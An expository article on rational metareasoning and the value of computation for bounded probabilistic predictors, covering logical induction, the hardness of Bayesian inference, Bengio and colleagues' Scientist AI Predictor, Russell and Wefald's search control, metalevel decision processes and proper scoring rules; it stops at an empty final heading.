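# Rational metareasoning and the value of computation in bounded predictors

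## Why a predictor with limited computation must hedge or compute further

Rational metareasoning is the study of how a reasoner with limited computing power should choose which computations to perform and when to stop. The idea comes from artificial intelligence and decision theory, where the reasoner is usually an agent deciding what to do. Psychologists have also used it to explain how long people think before they answer. A system that only reports probabilities faces a narrower version of the same problem. On each question, it can either compute further or stop and report a probability that reflects what it has not worked out.

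The definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7, so no observation of the world could add anything. A system that has to assign a probability to the digit being a 7 can immediately answer 10 per cent, because there are ten possible digits and it has no reason to favour any of them. It can also run a standard algorithm for the digits of π until it reaches the right place, and then answer 0 or 1. The computed answer is better but takes more computation, which a laptop can do in a moment for this digit. For the 10^100th digit, unless someone finds a shortcut, no machine will ever complete the computation, and 10 per cent is the best answer anyone can give.

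A *bounded predictor* is a system that reports probabilities for statements but has too little computation to work most of them out exactly. It *hedges* when it reports an intermediate probability instead of computing further. A *computation* here is any single internal step that can change the estimate, such as a simulation, a sample, a pass through a layer of a neural network, or a line of written reasoning.

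### Credences about deterministic facts

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defends assigning a probability such as 10 per cent to something that is already either true or false by separating two ways of being unsure what a known computer program will output. If the program's input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the observer has what the paper calls empirical uncertainty, which only looking at the coin will resolve. If the program computes a digit of π and the observer has not had time to work it out, the uncertainty is logical, and thinking is enough to resolve it. For a predictor, the useful term is *computational uncertainty*, meaning whatever uncertainty more computation would remove without new data.

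Orthodox probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit really is a 7. Then every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. In effect, the ideal reasoner has already done all the mathematics. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a "Dutch book". This argument also fails when computation is limited, because a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against any such reasoner by knowing one theorem that the reasoner has not proved.

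Logical induction repairs the argument by limiting the bookmaker too. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probabilities as prices. They require, roughly, that no trading strategy produced by a fast program (one whose running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size) can make unlimited profits over time while risking a limited sum. They construct an algorithm that meets this requirement. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm's probability for "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 per cent as n grows, because a trader who could keep beating that price would need a fast way to predict digits.

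A predictor can therefore reasonably hedge on a settled fact, but it must still decide how long to think before answering. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources badly, has guarantees that hold only in the long run, and does not "think about what to think about". For that last problem they point to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, whose *value of computation* weighs how much a computational step is expected to improve an answer or action against the time and other resources the step uses.

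### The Bayesian posterior and why it is intractable

With most questions about the world the best available answer is itself a probability, and the standard account of which probability is the Bayesian posterior. Take a set of theories T, each with a prior probability P(T), and some data D. Bayes' rule weights each theory by its prior times the probability that it assigned to the data:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

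The answer to a question y in a setting x is then the average of the theories' predictions under those weights, which statisticians call the posterior predictive:

P(y | x, D) = Σ_T P(y | x, T) × P(T | D)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, an AI system built around these two quantities. The system's prior for a theory falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior and two theories fit the data equally well, a theory that is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight of the other.

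The formulas are short, but evaluating them can require very long sums because a question rarely mentions everything that affects its answer. Bengio and colleagues use the example of wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet, given rain, is easy to state, but the probability of rain, given wet grass, depends on every combination of the other things that could have wet the grass, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler. With n unmentioned yes-or-no variables, the sum can have 2^n terms, which is about 10^30 for a hundred variables. The computation can be infeasible even when the rules are completely known. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but perfect play is out of computational reach.

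A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a diagram in which arrows run between variables without forming loops, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that computing exact conditional probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that a belief network can encode satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to some variables makes a given logical formula true. In this encoding, a fair coin flip sets each variable in the formula, and additional nodes compute the formula from the flips. The probability that the final node is true equals the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula,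 so finding out whether that probability is above zero solves the satisfiability problem.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability in a Bayesian network is also NP-hard, whether the estimate must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value or within a margin ε smaller than one half. Randomised algorithms do no better unless NP ⊆ RP, which most theorists disbelieve. The answer "one half" is always within one half of the truth, so in the worst case a predictor that has to answer quickly cannot guarantee a smaller error than it would get by hedging completely with that answer.

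The worst cases are not typical. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised method that works when no entry in the probability tables varies by too large a factor as the parent variables change. Huggins concludes that determinism makes inference hard, because probabilities close to 0 and 1 allow a network to encode a logic puzzle. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) points out that worst-case results leave plenty of room for methods that remove needless complexity from a particular problem.

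The amount of computation a bounded predictor needs varies enormously from query to query, so a uniform budget gives some queries more than they need and others too little. The queries that need the most computation tend to be those where facts follow strictly from other facts. Their correct answers are 0 or 1, so hedging with an intermediate probability loses the most accuracy on them.

### Amortized inference and the limits of a single pass

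*Amortized inference* does most of this computation in advance. Designers train a neural network to output approximate posterior probabilities directly, so each later query needs little computation. In the 2025 design of Bengio and colleagues, one network learns to generate theories with frequencies roughly proportional to their posterior weights. Its samples serve as synthetic data for a second network, the inference machine, which learns to answer questions. The training objective reaches its optimum only at the correct probabilities, so in principle more computation brings the answers closer to them. The older alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts a new search through possible explanations for each query. It can be very slow and can stay near one cluster of explanations while missing others.

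Amortization moves computation into training but does not eliminate it. A *fixed-depth network* passes every query through the same number of layers. Suppose a question requires applying a scrambling rule a thousand times, each time to the previous result, and the network has fifty layers that can each apply the rule once. Wider layers would not help, because the steps cannot run in parallel. Unless training has found a shortcut or stored the answer in the weights, the network can complete only fifty steps and must assign probabilities to the possible answers. The same limit applies to the digits of π. A finite set of weights can store only so many digits, the known methods take more steps for later digits, and the number of layers is fixed. Beyond some position, the network should therefore give each possible digit a probability of 10 per cent.

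Bengio and colleagues accept that a finite inference network cannot give the most accurate answer to every query. They liken its immediate output to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, fast, intuitive judgement that is prone to bias and often incoherent.

An *adaptive-depth network* can spend more steps on some queries than on others, for instance by running the same block of layers repeatedly until a halting signal computed from its own state crosses a threshold. Such a network has a *stopping rule*, and researchers can study what the rule responds to. A predictor that writes out intermediate reasoning can vary which computations it performs as well as how many, because each line it writes becomes input to its next pass and affects what it computes next. Its reasoning can run as long as the budget allows. A fixed-depth network cannot vary how long it runs, although training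 may still lead it to devote its layers to one part of a problem over another. Because of these differences, applying evidence about one architecture to another requires a separate argument.

Flexible depth matters only when computation is scarce, because otherwise a predictor loses nothing by always taking extra steps. Designers can make computation scarce by capping it or by adding a *computation penalty*, a loss per step in the same units as the score for the answer.

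### How the Scientist AI Predictor answers

Scientist AI is a useful case because its central component, the Predictor, is a bounded predictor by design. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation where Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors work, gives the simplest description of it. In its example, the Predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs a probability of 0.05.

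Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the mechanism. They write Q(y | x) for the Predictor's estimate that y is true given x, and P_n for the exact posterior that Q approximates. The Predictor can return the result of a neural-network pass as it stands. Alternatively it can draw on a trained companion model, the Explainer, which proposes a small set of further statements that bear on the query. These are latent statements, meaning that the data do not directly settle whether they are true. The Predictor samples truth values for them, estimates y in the light of each sample, and averages over K samples:

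Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × Σ_k Q(y | x, z_k)

Here z_k is the kth set of latent statements with its sampled truth values. The paper gives the example of a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess from the axioms. In an illustration with invented numbers, the direct pass assigns the conjecture a probability of 0.60. The Explainer then proposes a lemma, and the Predictor assigns 0.90 to the lemma, 0.95 to the conjecture if the lemma holds, and 0.30 to the conjecture if it fails. With enough samples, the average approaches 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885.

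For an exact posterior, the laws of probability require the direct answer and the average to agree. A bounded predictor can show a gap between them because its direct pass left some inference undone. The average of 0.885 isn't necessarily more accurate, since any mistake the Predictor makes about the lemma carries over into the average. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

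They write Q for the answer by either route, and their definition doesn't specify which queries get the longer treatment. The 2025 paper comes closer to a rule. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a variable-length stage, trained to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty in the answer to the particular question. This implicitly weighs the added computation against the reduction in uncertainty.

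That paper also introduces the term "computational uncertainty". Bengio and colleagues use it mainly for errors that remain after finite training and that further training on synthetic examples would reduce. They also use it for uncertainty that generating explanations at query time could remove. When a question arrives, the Predictor has a choice to make only about this second kind.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues connect the idea to entropy, a measure of indecision that is zero for a certain answer and greatest at a probability of one half. The prior and the data determine the exact posterior probability of any statement. A claim such as "the posterior probability of rain is below 0.1" is therefore true or false, and any doubt the Predictor expresses about that claim comes from insufficient computation. Doubt about the rain itself comes from both insufficient computation and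 limited data. A 10 per cent answer about the digit of π has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the 5 per cent answer about Montreal has 0.29 bits. More computation could remove all of the doubt about the digit but probably little of the doubt about the weather. A sensible rule for allocating computation must distinguish these cases, which is impossible from the two reported numbers alone. Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying computational uncertainty to future work.

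The standard of caution that Bengio and colleagues set penalizes only overconfidence. A Predictor fails it on a query when Q is nearly certain but the exact posterior P_n is not. At a tolerance of 0.1, for example, it fails when Q exceeds 0.95 while P_n is below 0.90. A Predictor that forever reports 10 per cent for every digit of π never fails. The pressure to compute further therefore has to come from the training objective, which they require to be zero only when Q matches the posterior on every query, so any needless hedge keeps the objective above zero.

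If training combines such an objective with a penalty for each extra step, it will favour networks that compute further only when the expected improvement outweighs the penalty. It is disputed whether those networks would learn *metareasoning* in a full sense, using an internal estimate of what later steps would yield to choose the present one. They might instead learn to halt when some easily computed signal looks settled, and score about as well without anticipating anything. It is also disputed whether a predictor that did learn metareasoning would be an agent, if it planned its own thinking but had no stake in anything else. Bengio and colleagues designed the Predictor to have no goals that its answers could serve, but choosing computations for their expected results looks, at least on its face, like pursuing a goal.

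## Russell and Wefald's value of computation

Russell and Wefald built their theory for agents, which think in order to act. They treat each computation as an action that directly changes only the agent's own estimates and the time elapsed. Its value must come from its influence on the next external action, such as a move in a game. If an agent thinks for a minute and then does what it would have done anyway, it has lost a minute and gained nothing, no matter how much it learned.

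### Origins

The idea grew out of the economics of information. In 1966 Ronald Howard showed how to value a piece of information by how much it would improve a later decision. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) credit J. E. Matheson with applying the same reasoning to computation in 1968. That same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed the idea as a way to control search in chess programs. Good later used the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility while taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating.

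Eric Horvitz studied the problem in the 1980s under the name *expected value of computation*. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman applied the idea in medicine to control how much effort a system puts into a problem before it acts or turns to another one.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) derived the utility of a search step from a model of the program doing the searching. Other methods for guiding search scored each step by a convenient proxy for its usefulness. In 1991, Russell and Wefald set out the general theory in an article, *Principles of metareasoning*, and a book, *Do the Right Thing*.

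### The expected gain from a change of action

Call the external action that the agent currently prefers α. After a computation S the agent prefers some action α_S, which may be α again. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the book's third chapter, gives the net value of the computation as

V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|)

Here U is the utility of an external action, ignoring time, |S| is the duration of the computation, and TC is the time cost of a delay of that length. Subtracting the time cost as a separate term assumes that a delay lowers utility by the same amount whichever action the agent takes. This assumption fails for a driver deciding whether to brake, because each moment of thought makes braking less useful but doesn't change the value of driving on.

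The agent cannot know α_S before it has run S, so it has to take an expectation over the possible results. Let p(u) be the joint probability distribution of the estimates u that the actions will have after S, and let p_α be the part of it that concerns α. Then

E[V(S)] = ∫ max(u) p(u) du − ∫ u p_α(u) du − TC(|S|)

The first integral is the expected value of whichever action will look best after the computation. The second is the expected value of α, also judged after the computation. A computation that raises the estimate of α raises both terms equally, so it adds no value. One that lowers the estimate does no harm, since α was that bad all along, and it helps if it leads the agent to switch to a better action.

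Many computations change the estimate of only one action, and the formula then becomes much simpler. Write a for the current estimate of the preferred action, b for that of the runner-up, and x for the new estimate that the computation produces. If the computation concerns a rival action, the agent switches only when x exceeds a, and it then gains the difference:

Expected benefit = ∫ from a to ∞ of (x − a) p(x) dx

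If the computation concerns the preferred action itself, the agent switches only when x falls below b, and what it gains is the loss it avoids:

Expected benefit = ∫ from −∞ to b of (b − x) p(x) dx

*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written while the 1991 article was in press, gives the first formula and calls the other cases analogous. The second formula follows from the general integral when only the estimate of α changes.

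Suppose an agent estimates the utilities of two actions at 10 and 8. A computation about the second action will change its estimate to 13 or 3, with equal probability. At 13 the agent switches to the second action and gains 3, and at 3 it stays with the first and gains nothing, so the expected gain is 1.5 before accounting for time. If the delay reduces utility by 1, the agent should run the computation, and if it reduces utility by 2, the agent should act at once. A computation that can change the second estimate by at most 1 has no value even if it takes no time, because the estimate could only rise to 9 and the agent would still choose the first action.

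A computation about the first action has value only if it lowers that action's estimate below 8, the estimate for the second. Suppose it is equally likely to move the estimate from 10 to 14 or to 6. A rise to 14 doesn't change the agent's choice, so it adds nothing. After a fall to 6, the agent takes the second action and gets 8 instead of 6. The computation is therefore worth half of 2, or 1.

In these examples the average of the possible new estimates equals the old one. It has to, because an agent that expected its estimate to rise should have raised it already. What gives a computation value is therefore the spread of its possible results compared with the gap between the actions. If the new estimate of the second action follows a bell curve around 8, the expected benefit is under 0.01 when the standard deviation is 1, about 0.17 when it is 2, and about 0.79 when it is 4. (A predictor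 reports a number instead of picking from a short list of actions, so its utilities have to come from a scoring rule, and much smaller changes can matter.)

### Simplifying assumptions

The benefit of one computation often depends on the computations that come after it, so an agent that applied the definition exactly would have to consider every sequence of computations it might carry out. Russell and Wefald avoided this with several simplifying assumptions.

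The *meta-greedy assumption* limits the comparison to single steps rather than whole sequences. The agent estimates the eventual effect of each available step, takes the best one and repeats. This loses nothing if the estimates are right, but they are hard to get right for a step that only prepares for later ones, such as filling in a table that later steps will use, because such a step changes no estimate by itself. Liu lists this problem of dividing credit among the steps of an unfinished computation.

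The *single-step assumption* values each step as if the agent had to act immediately after it, and a rule that uses this assumption is a *myopic rule*. It fails when changing the agent's choice takes more than one step. In the example with actions at 10 and 8, suppose a first simulation would move the estimate for the second action to 9.5 or 6.5 with equal chance. Neither result exceeds 10, so the myopic rule gives the simulation a value of zero and stops. But if, after a result of 9.5, a second simulation would move the estimate to 13 or 6 with equal chance, that second simulation is worth 1.5. The agent reaches it half the time, so the plan of running the first simulation and continuing only after a 9.5 is worth 0.75. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.1, the plan reduces it by 0.15 on average, leaving a net value of 0.60, which the myopic rule misses.

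Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general". It holds where computation has diminishing returns, so that each step improves the decision less than the one before. Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy would compute in any state where the myopic rule would, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. They also proved a partial converse, that stopping is optimal if the myopic rule would stop in the current state and in every state that further computation could lead to.

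*Subtree independence* is the assumption that each computation changes the estimated value of only one external action. It makes the one-variable formulas usable in games, because each position the program examines then affects the estimate of only one current move. The assumption fails in games when different orders of moves lead to the same position. It fails more seriously in planning, because many plans pass through the same state and a discovery about that state changes the estimated value of all of them.

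### Results in Othello and Go

Russell and Wefald built the algorithm MGSS* on these assumptions. It calculates the expected net value of each possible expansion of its search tree, carries out the one with the highest value, and repeats this until no expansion has a positive value. Then it plays the move with the best estimate. If no change in a position's value could alter which move looks best, the integral for that position is zero, and MGSS* ignores everything below it. Alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games, also discards positions that cannot affect the result, but it examines all the others to a fixed depth.

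In 1989 Russell and Wefald reported that their program MGSS* soundly beat alpha-beta at Othello while expanding significantly fewer positions, although both programs used the same evaluation function. MGSS* had to generate all the replies to a position at once, even when the first one or two made the rest unnecessary. Russell removed this limitation in a second version, MGSS2, which generates replies one at a time.

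To do this the program needs an estimate for a position whose replies it has only partly examined. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each unexamined reply can only lower the position's value. If the replies' values come independently from a distribution in which a value falls below x with probability Q(x), the chance that at least one of m unexamined replies falls below x is

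1 − (1 − Q(x))^m

If each of ten replies has a 10 per cent chance of being that bad, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them is. The program uses this distribution and the worst reply found so far to calculate the expected value of the position, and from that what it would gain by looking at one more reply.

Against alpha-beta at depth 2, MGSS2 won eight games and lost eight while generating 9,280 positions to its opponent's 44,866. Against alpha-beta at depth 6, it won six games and lost two while generating 76,371 positions to 4,640,323, a ratio of about 1 to 60. Russell calls these results preliminary, and eight games are weak evidence of which program is stronger. The gap in positions is too large to be due to luck, but it does not measure the time saved, because each step of MGSS2 requires calculations that alpha-beta does not perform. Russell describes the full formula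 as hard to evaluate during play, and his program relies on tables and approximations.

Russell expected larger gains in Go, where each position allows many more moves. By the time Hay and colleagues tested the idea in Go, successful programs were judging moves by playing out simulated games, and they commonly used a rule called UCT to choose what to simulate. UCT comes from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and keeps whatever each pull pays. The gambler has reason to avoid a machine that looks bad, but a simulated game takes the same computation whether the program wins or loses it, so simulating a poor-looking move makes sense if the result might change the choice. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, since their designers assumed an endless series of pulls.

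Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose which immediate move to simulate using an upper bound on the value of the information. Deeper in the tree, it still used UCT. It stopped simulating when the bound fell below a fixed threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64 per cent of 1,000 games against the original. Its advantage was largest with intermediate numbers of simulations, because stopping early led to badly chosen moves when there were too few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when there were many.

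### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues also stated the full problem that the myopic rule approximates. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which each action leads to a new state with a known probability and brings a reward. In a *metalevel decision process* the choices are about thinking:

- A state is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far, which fixes its beliefs.
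- The actions are the computations still available, plus one action that stops and acts.
- The probability of moving to a new state is the probability, given the results so far, that the chosen computation will return a particular result.
- Each computation brings a reward of −c, where c is its cost, and stopping brings the expected utility of the external action that then looks best.

If a policy performs N computations before it stops, and μ_i is the final estimate of external action i, the policy's value is

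E[max_i μ_i − cN]

In this framework, the value of a computation is the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the utility lost to all the steps involved. The value no longer depends on the single-step assumption.

The main example in the paper is a choice among actions that each succeed at an unknown rate. At the start, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each simulation of an action yields a success or a failure, and after s successes in n simulations, the agent estimates the action's success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

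Hay and colleagues derived limits on how many computations an optimal policy performs. In any metalevel decision process of this kind, the expected number is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain, on average, by learning the true utility of every action before choosing. If that value is 0.2 and c is 0.001, the optimal policy performs at most 200 computations on average. When the agent compares one uncertain action with an alternative whose success rate it knows, the optimal policy never performs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 for the same c.

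A limit on the average number of computations does not always imply a limit on the actual number, and Hay and colleagues give a counterexample. One action succeeds with probability 1/2. The other succeeds with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, which are equally likely, and the agent can simulate it. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so the agent's belief depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.006, the best policy is to continue until this difference reaches two in either direction.

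Starting from zero, two simulations bring the difference back to zero with probability 4/9. (The paper gives 1/3, but 4/9 follows from its own success rates.) The agent then has the same beliefs it started with. If thinking was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again, because the agent cannot recover what it has already spent. After 28 simulations it has spent 0.168, slightly more than the 1/6 by which the better success rate exceeds the known alternative, but it should still continue if the difference is zero.

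Only about one run in 85,000 gets that far. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stops with probability one, so endless deliberation is possible but has probability zero. The example still refutes the intuitive rule that an agent should never spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. It also means that a designer who needs an answer by a certain time must add a deadline, since the optimal policy may not stop by then.

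### Approximating the best policy

In principle, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last permitted computation, but the number of states grows too fast with the number of actions. With two uncertain actions and up to 24 simulations, there are 20,475 possible combinations of successes and failures. With five actions there are about 131 million, and with 25 actions about 10^19.

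Scoring each action separately would avoid this growth. In ordinary bandit problems, a separate score for each machine, called its Gittins index, is enough to find the best policy. Hay and colleagues show by example that separate scores are not enough in metareasoning. The first action is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. The agent can learn the first action's value or the second's, at a loss of 0.2 in utility.

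If the third action is worth 0, the second has the highest expected value, 1.0. Checking the first action is then worth 0.25 before cost, and checking the second alone is worth nothing, since even its lower value exceeds the expected values of the others. If the third action is worth 1, the agent has a good alternative if the second turns out to have its lower value. Checking the second is then worth 0.375, more than checking the first. The value of the third action therefore affects which check is better, even though the two uncertain actions are the same in both cases.

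For each external action, the *blinkered policy* of Hay and colleagues assumes that all further computation will concern that action alone, and works out the best plan under this restriction. It then takes the first step of the most valuable plan. The policy requires each computation to bear on only one action, as in subtree independence. It can look any number of steps ahead, but considers only one action at a time, and the time needed to calculate it grows only in proportion to the number of actions. In tests with 25 actions, it did significantly better than every other method tested. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty for each computation fell, because it soon reached states in which no single simulation could change the choice.

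Callaway, Gul and colleagues, in *Learning to select computations* (2018), took a different approach, which they call Bayesian metalevel policy search. They start from two quantities that are easier to calculate than the full value of computation. One is the myopic value of information, the benefit of deciding immediately after the next step. The other is the value of perfect information. If more computation always improves the expected decision, the benefit of performing a step and continuing optimally lies between the two. They therefore approximate the value of a computation as

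w₁ × (myopic value) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about the relevant part) − w₄ × (cost)

The third term covers only the quantities that the computation bears on, since an agent with many options will usually investigate only a few. The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, to allow for the cost of later steps. To learn the weights, the algorithm runs many simulated decisions with one set, measures the average reward after costs, and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next set.

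In one test, the agent gathers evidence before making a yes-or-no prediction, and Callaway and colleagues could calculate the true value of each computation. When the penalty for each step was 0.001, the best fit gave a weight of 0.76 to perfect information and 0.46 to the myopic value, and multiplied the penalty by 4.5. When the penalty was 0.1, the best fit put all the weight on the myopic value and left the penalty unchanged. This makes sense because, if the penalty makes only one step worthwhile, the agent loses nothing by assuming that step will be its last.

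Callaway and colleagues then compared methods on two harder problems. In the first, the agent chose among two to five options with unknown success rates. In the second, it planned a route through a branching tree and could use computation to reveal the reward at each point. The scores are average rewards minus the cost of computation, given per step of the route for the planning problem.

| Method | Choosing among options | Planning a route |
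|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | not calculated for larger trees |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | not tested |
| Always computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned weights helped little where the blinkered policy's assumption held, and more in planning, where one computation affects many routes. On the smaller trees, for which Callaway and colleagues could find the optimal policy, their method reached 98.4 per cent of the optimal policy's score. The deep reinforcement learning system, a general-purpose network without the special quantities, did worse than the myopic rule even after more than 200,000 training episodes. The method's success therefore owes much to the designers' knowledge of which quantities to supply.

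Calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the agent's model. The method also assumes that the agent knows precisely how each computation will affect its beliefs, which is rarely true outside a constructed test.

### The regress objection

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent deciding how long to think has to spend time on that decision, and it could then ask whether that time was well spent. In a master's thesis, *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, Frank (1994) describes the difficulty as a paradox: "it can be a bad decision to try to make a very good decision". He argues that decision theory cannot settle whether a limited agent should apply the theory in a given case or simply guess.

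Horvitz and John Breese responded by asking how an agent should divide its resources between metareasoning and the problem itself. Suppose a system has 100 seconds, and each second of metareasoning speeds up its later work by 5 per cent of the original speed. The best division is 40 seconds of metareasoning and 60 of work. The work then goes three times as fast, so the system does as much as it would have done in 180 seconds without metareasoning. A designer who knows the speedup in advance can build the division into the system. The regress comes back if the system has to estimate the speedup for each problem.

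The time spent on metareasoning matters less when it is short compared with the computations being controlled. Callaway and colleagues tested this with an imaginary emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. She can run weather simulations that take between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. Choosing the next simulation by their method took one to three milliseconds. Even when they assumed it took 3.6 seconds, the manager ran at most one fewer simulation because of metareasoning, and her decisions were better than if she had divided the simulations evenly among the cities. Learning the weights took much longer, but this was done before the emergency began. The comparison would be less favourable for a system whose computations take only milliseconds each.

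Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argue that the regress comes from optimizing the wrong thing. Good's type II rationality asks for the best deliberation before each decision, and treats the machinery that selects the deliberation as if it were free. Finding the best deliberation is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian propose optimizing the whole program instead. For a machine M, a set of environments E and the set L_M of programs that M can run, a *bounded-optimal* program is

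l_opt = the program l in L_M that maximizes V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in those environments. The program pays for any metareasoning it does out of its own running time, so there is no free level at which the regress could start. Such a program must also exist on any machine with finite memory. A computer with eight megabytes can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them will have the best expected score at tournament chess against grandmasters, even though nobody knows which.

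Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program in simple cases, where a program is a sequence of ready-made decision procedures. In one example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If each second used reduces the value by 0.05, the best program runs only the third procedure, for a net value of 0.35. With a known deadline at 6 seconds, the best program runs only the second. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a ten-second period, the third procedure by itself has an expected value of 0.21, because it has a 30 per cent chance of finishing, and the second by itself has an expected value of 0.25. The designer has already done the metareasoning, so none of these single-procedure programs does any.

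Someone still has to find the program, which can take a great deal of work. Bounded optimality moves that work to the design stage, where one search can serve every decision the program later makes. The definition also places no requirements on the program's internal workings. Russell and Subramanian agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating". The best program for a given machine may estimate the value of its computations as it runs or follow a fixed rule that suits its environment. The possibility of a fixed rule also matters for trained networks.

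## What further computation is worth when the output is a probability

Russell and Wefald valued a computation by how much it might improve the agent's action. A bounded predictor's only external action is to report a probability. The rule that scores this probability determines how much another step of computation is worth, and sometimes whether it is worth anything.

### Scoring a reported probability

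Suppose a predictor reports a probability q for a statement, which then turns out to be true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Two common rules charge it as follows, and lower is better:

Log loss = −ln q if the statement is true, −ln(1 − q) if it is false

Brier loss = (y − q)²

Log loss is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a predictor gives a probability of 10 per cent that some digit of π is a 7, its log loss is 2.30 when the digit is a 7 and 0.11 when it isn't. Its Brier loss is 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

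A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its actual credence, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Both of these rules are strictly proper. For a forecaster with credence p who reports q, the expected Brier loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

so misreporting adds the square of the discrepancy. With log loss, misreporting adds p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is also zero only when q = p. A predictor with a credence of 0.10 that reports 0.05 adds 0.021 to its expected log loss and 0.0025 to its expected Brier loss.

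A scoring rule can look reasonable without being proper. If the penalty were the distance between y and q, the expected loss would be p + q(1 − 2p), which is smallest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A predictor trained on that rule would learn to give every digit a probability of 0 of being a 7, instead of expressing its uncertainty.

### The value of a computation as a fall in entropy

A predictor is *calibrated* if its reports match frequencies, so that among the statements to which it gives 40 per cent, about 40 per cent are true. When a calibrated predictor reports its credence p, its expected log loss is

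H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is the entropy of the credence. Now suppose a computation can return several results. The predictor gives result r a probability P(r), and its credence after seeing r will be p_r. Its expected loss after the computation is the average of the new entropies, so the computation improves the expected score by

H(p) − Σ_r P(r) × H(p_r)

This expected fall in entropy is the *mutual information* between the result of the computation and the answer to the question. If the predictor must answer immediately after the computation, the computation's net value is this mutual information minus a penalty for the resources it uses.

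Statisticians use the same calculation to plan experiments. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) defines the value of an experiment as the expected improvement in score over the prior forecast. With the log score, this value is a measure of information gain that Dennis Lindley introduced in 1956. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) also derives entropy and mutual information from the log score.

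The result of a calculation is already settled, unlike the result of an experiment. So when the formula is applied to computations, its probabilities have to represent the predictor's own uncertainty about both the result and the answer.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the entropy of the result minus the entropy the result would still have if the answer were known. A computation can therefore have a very unpredictable result and no value. For example, if a predictor has to predict a digit of π, computing a digit of e has no value, even if the predictor can't guess that digit in advance, because knowing the digit of π would not make the digit of e any easier to guess.

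For the Brier loss, the same subtraction gives Σ_r P(r) × (p_r − p)², the variance of the new credence. Under either rule, a computation is worth more the further it is expected to move the predictor's credence.

Further computation can be worth at most the entropy of the current credence, which for a yes-or-no question is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If each step subtracts 0.03 nats from a predictor's score, the limit that Hay and colleagues proved for optimal policies implies that the predictor should average at most about 23 steps on any such question.

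### Why small changes of credence count

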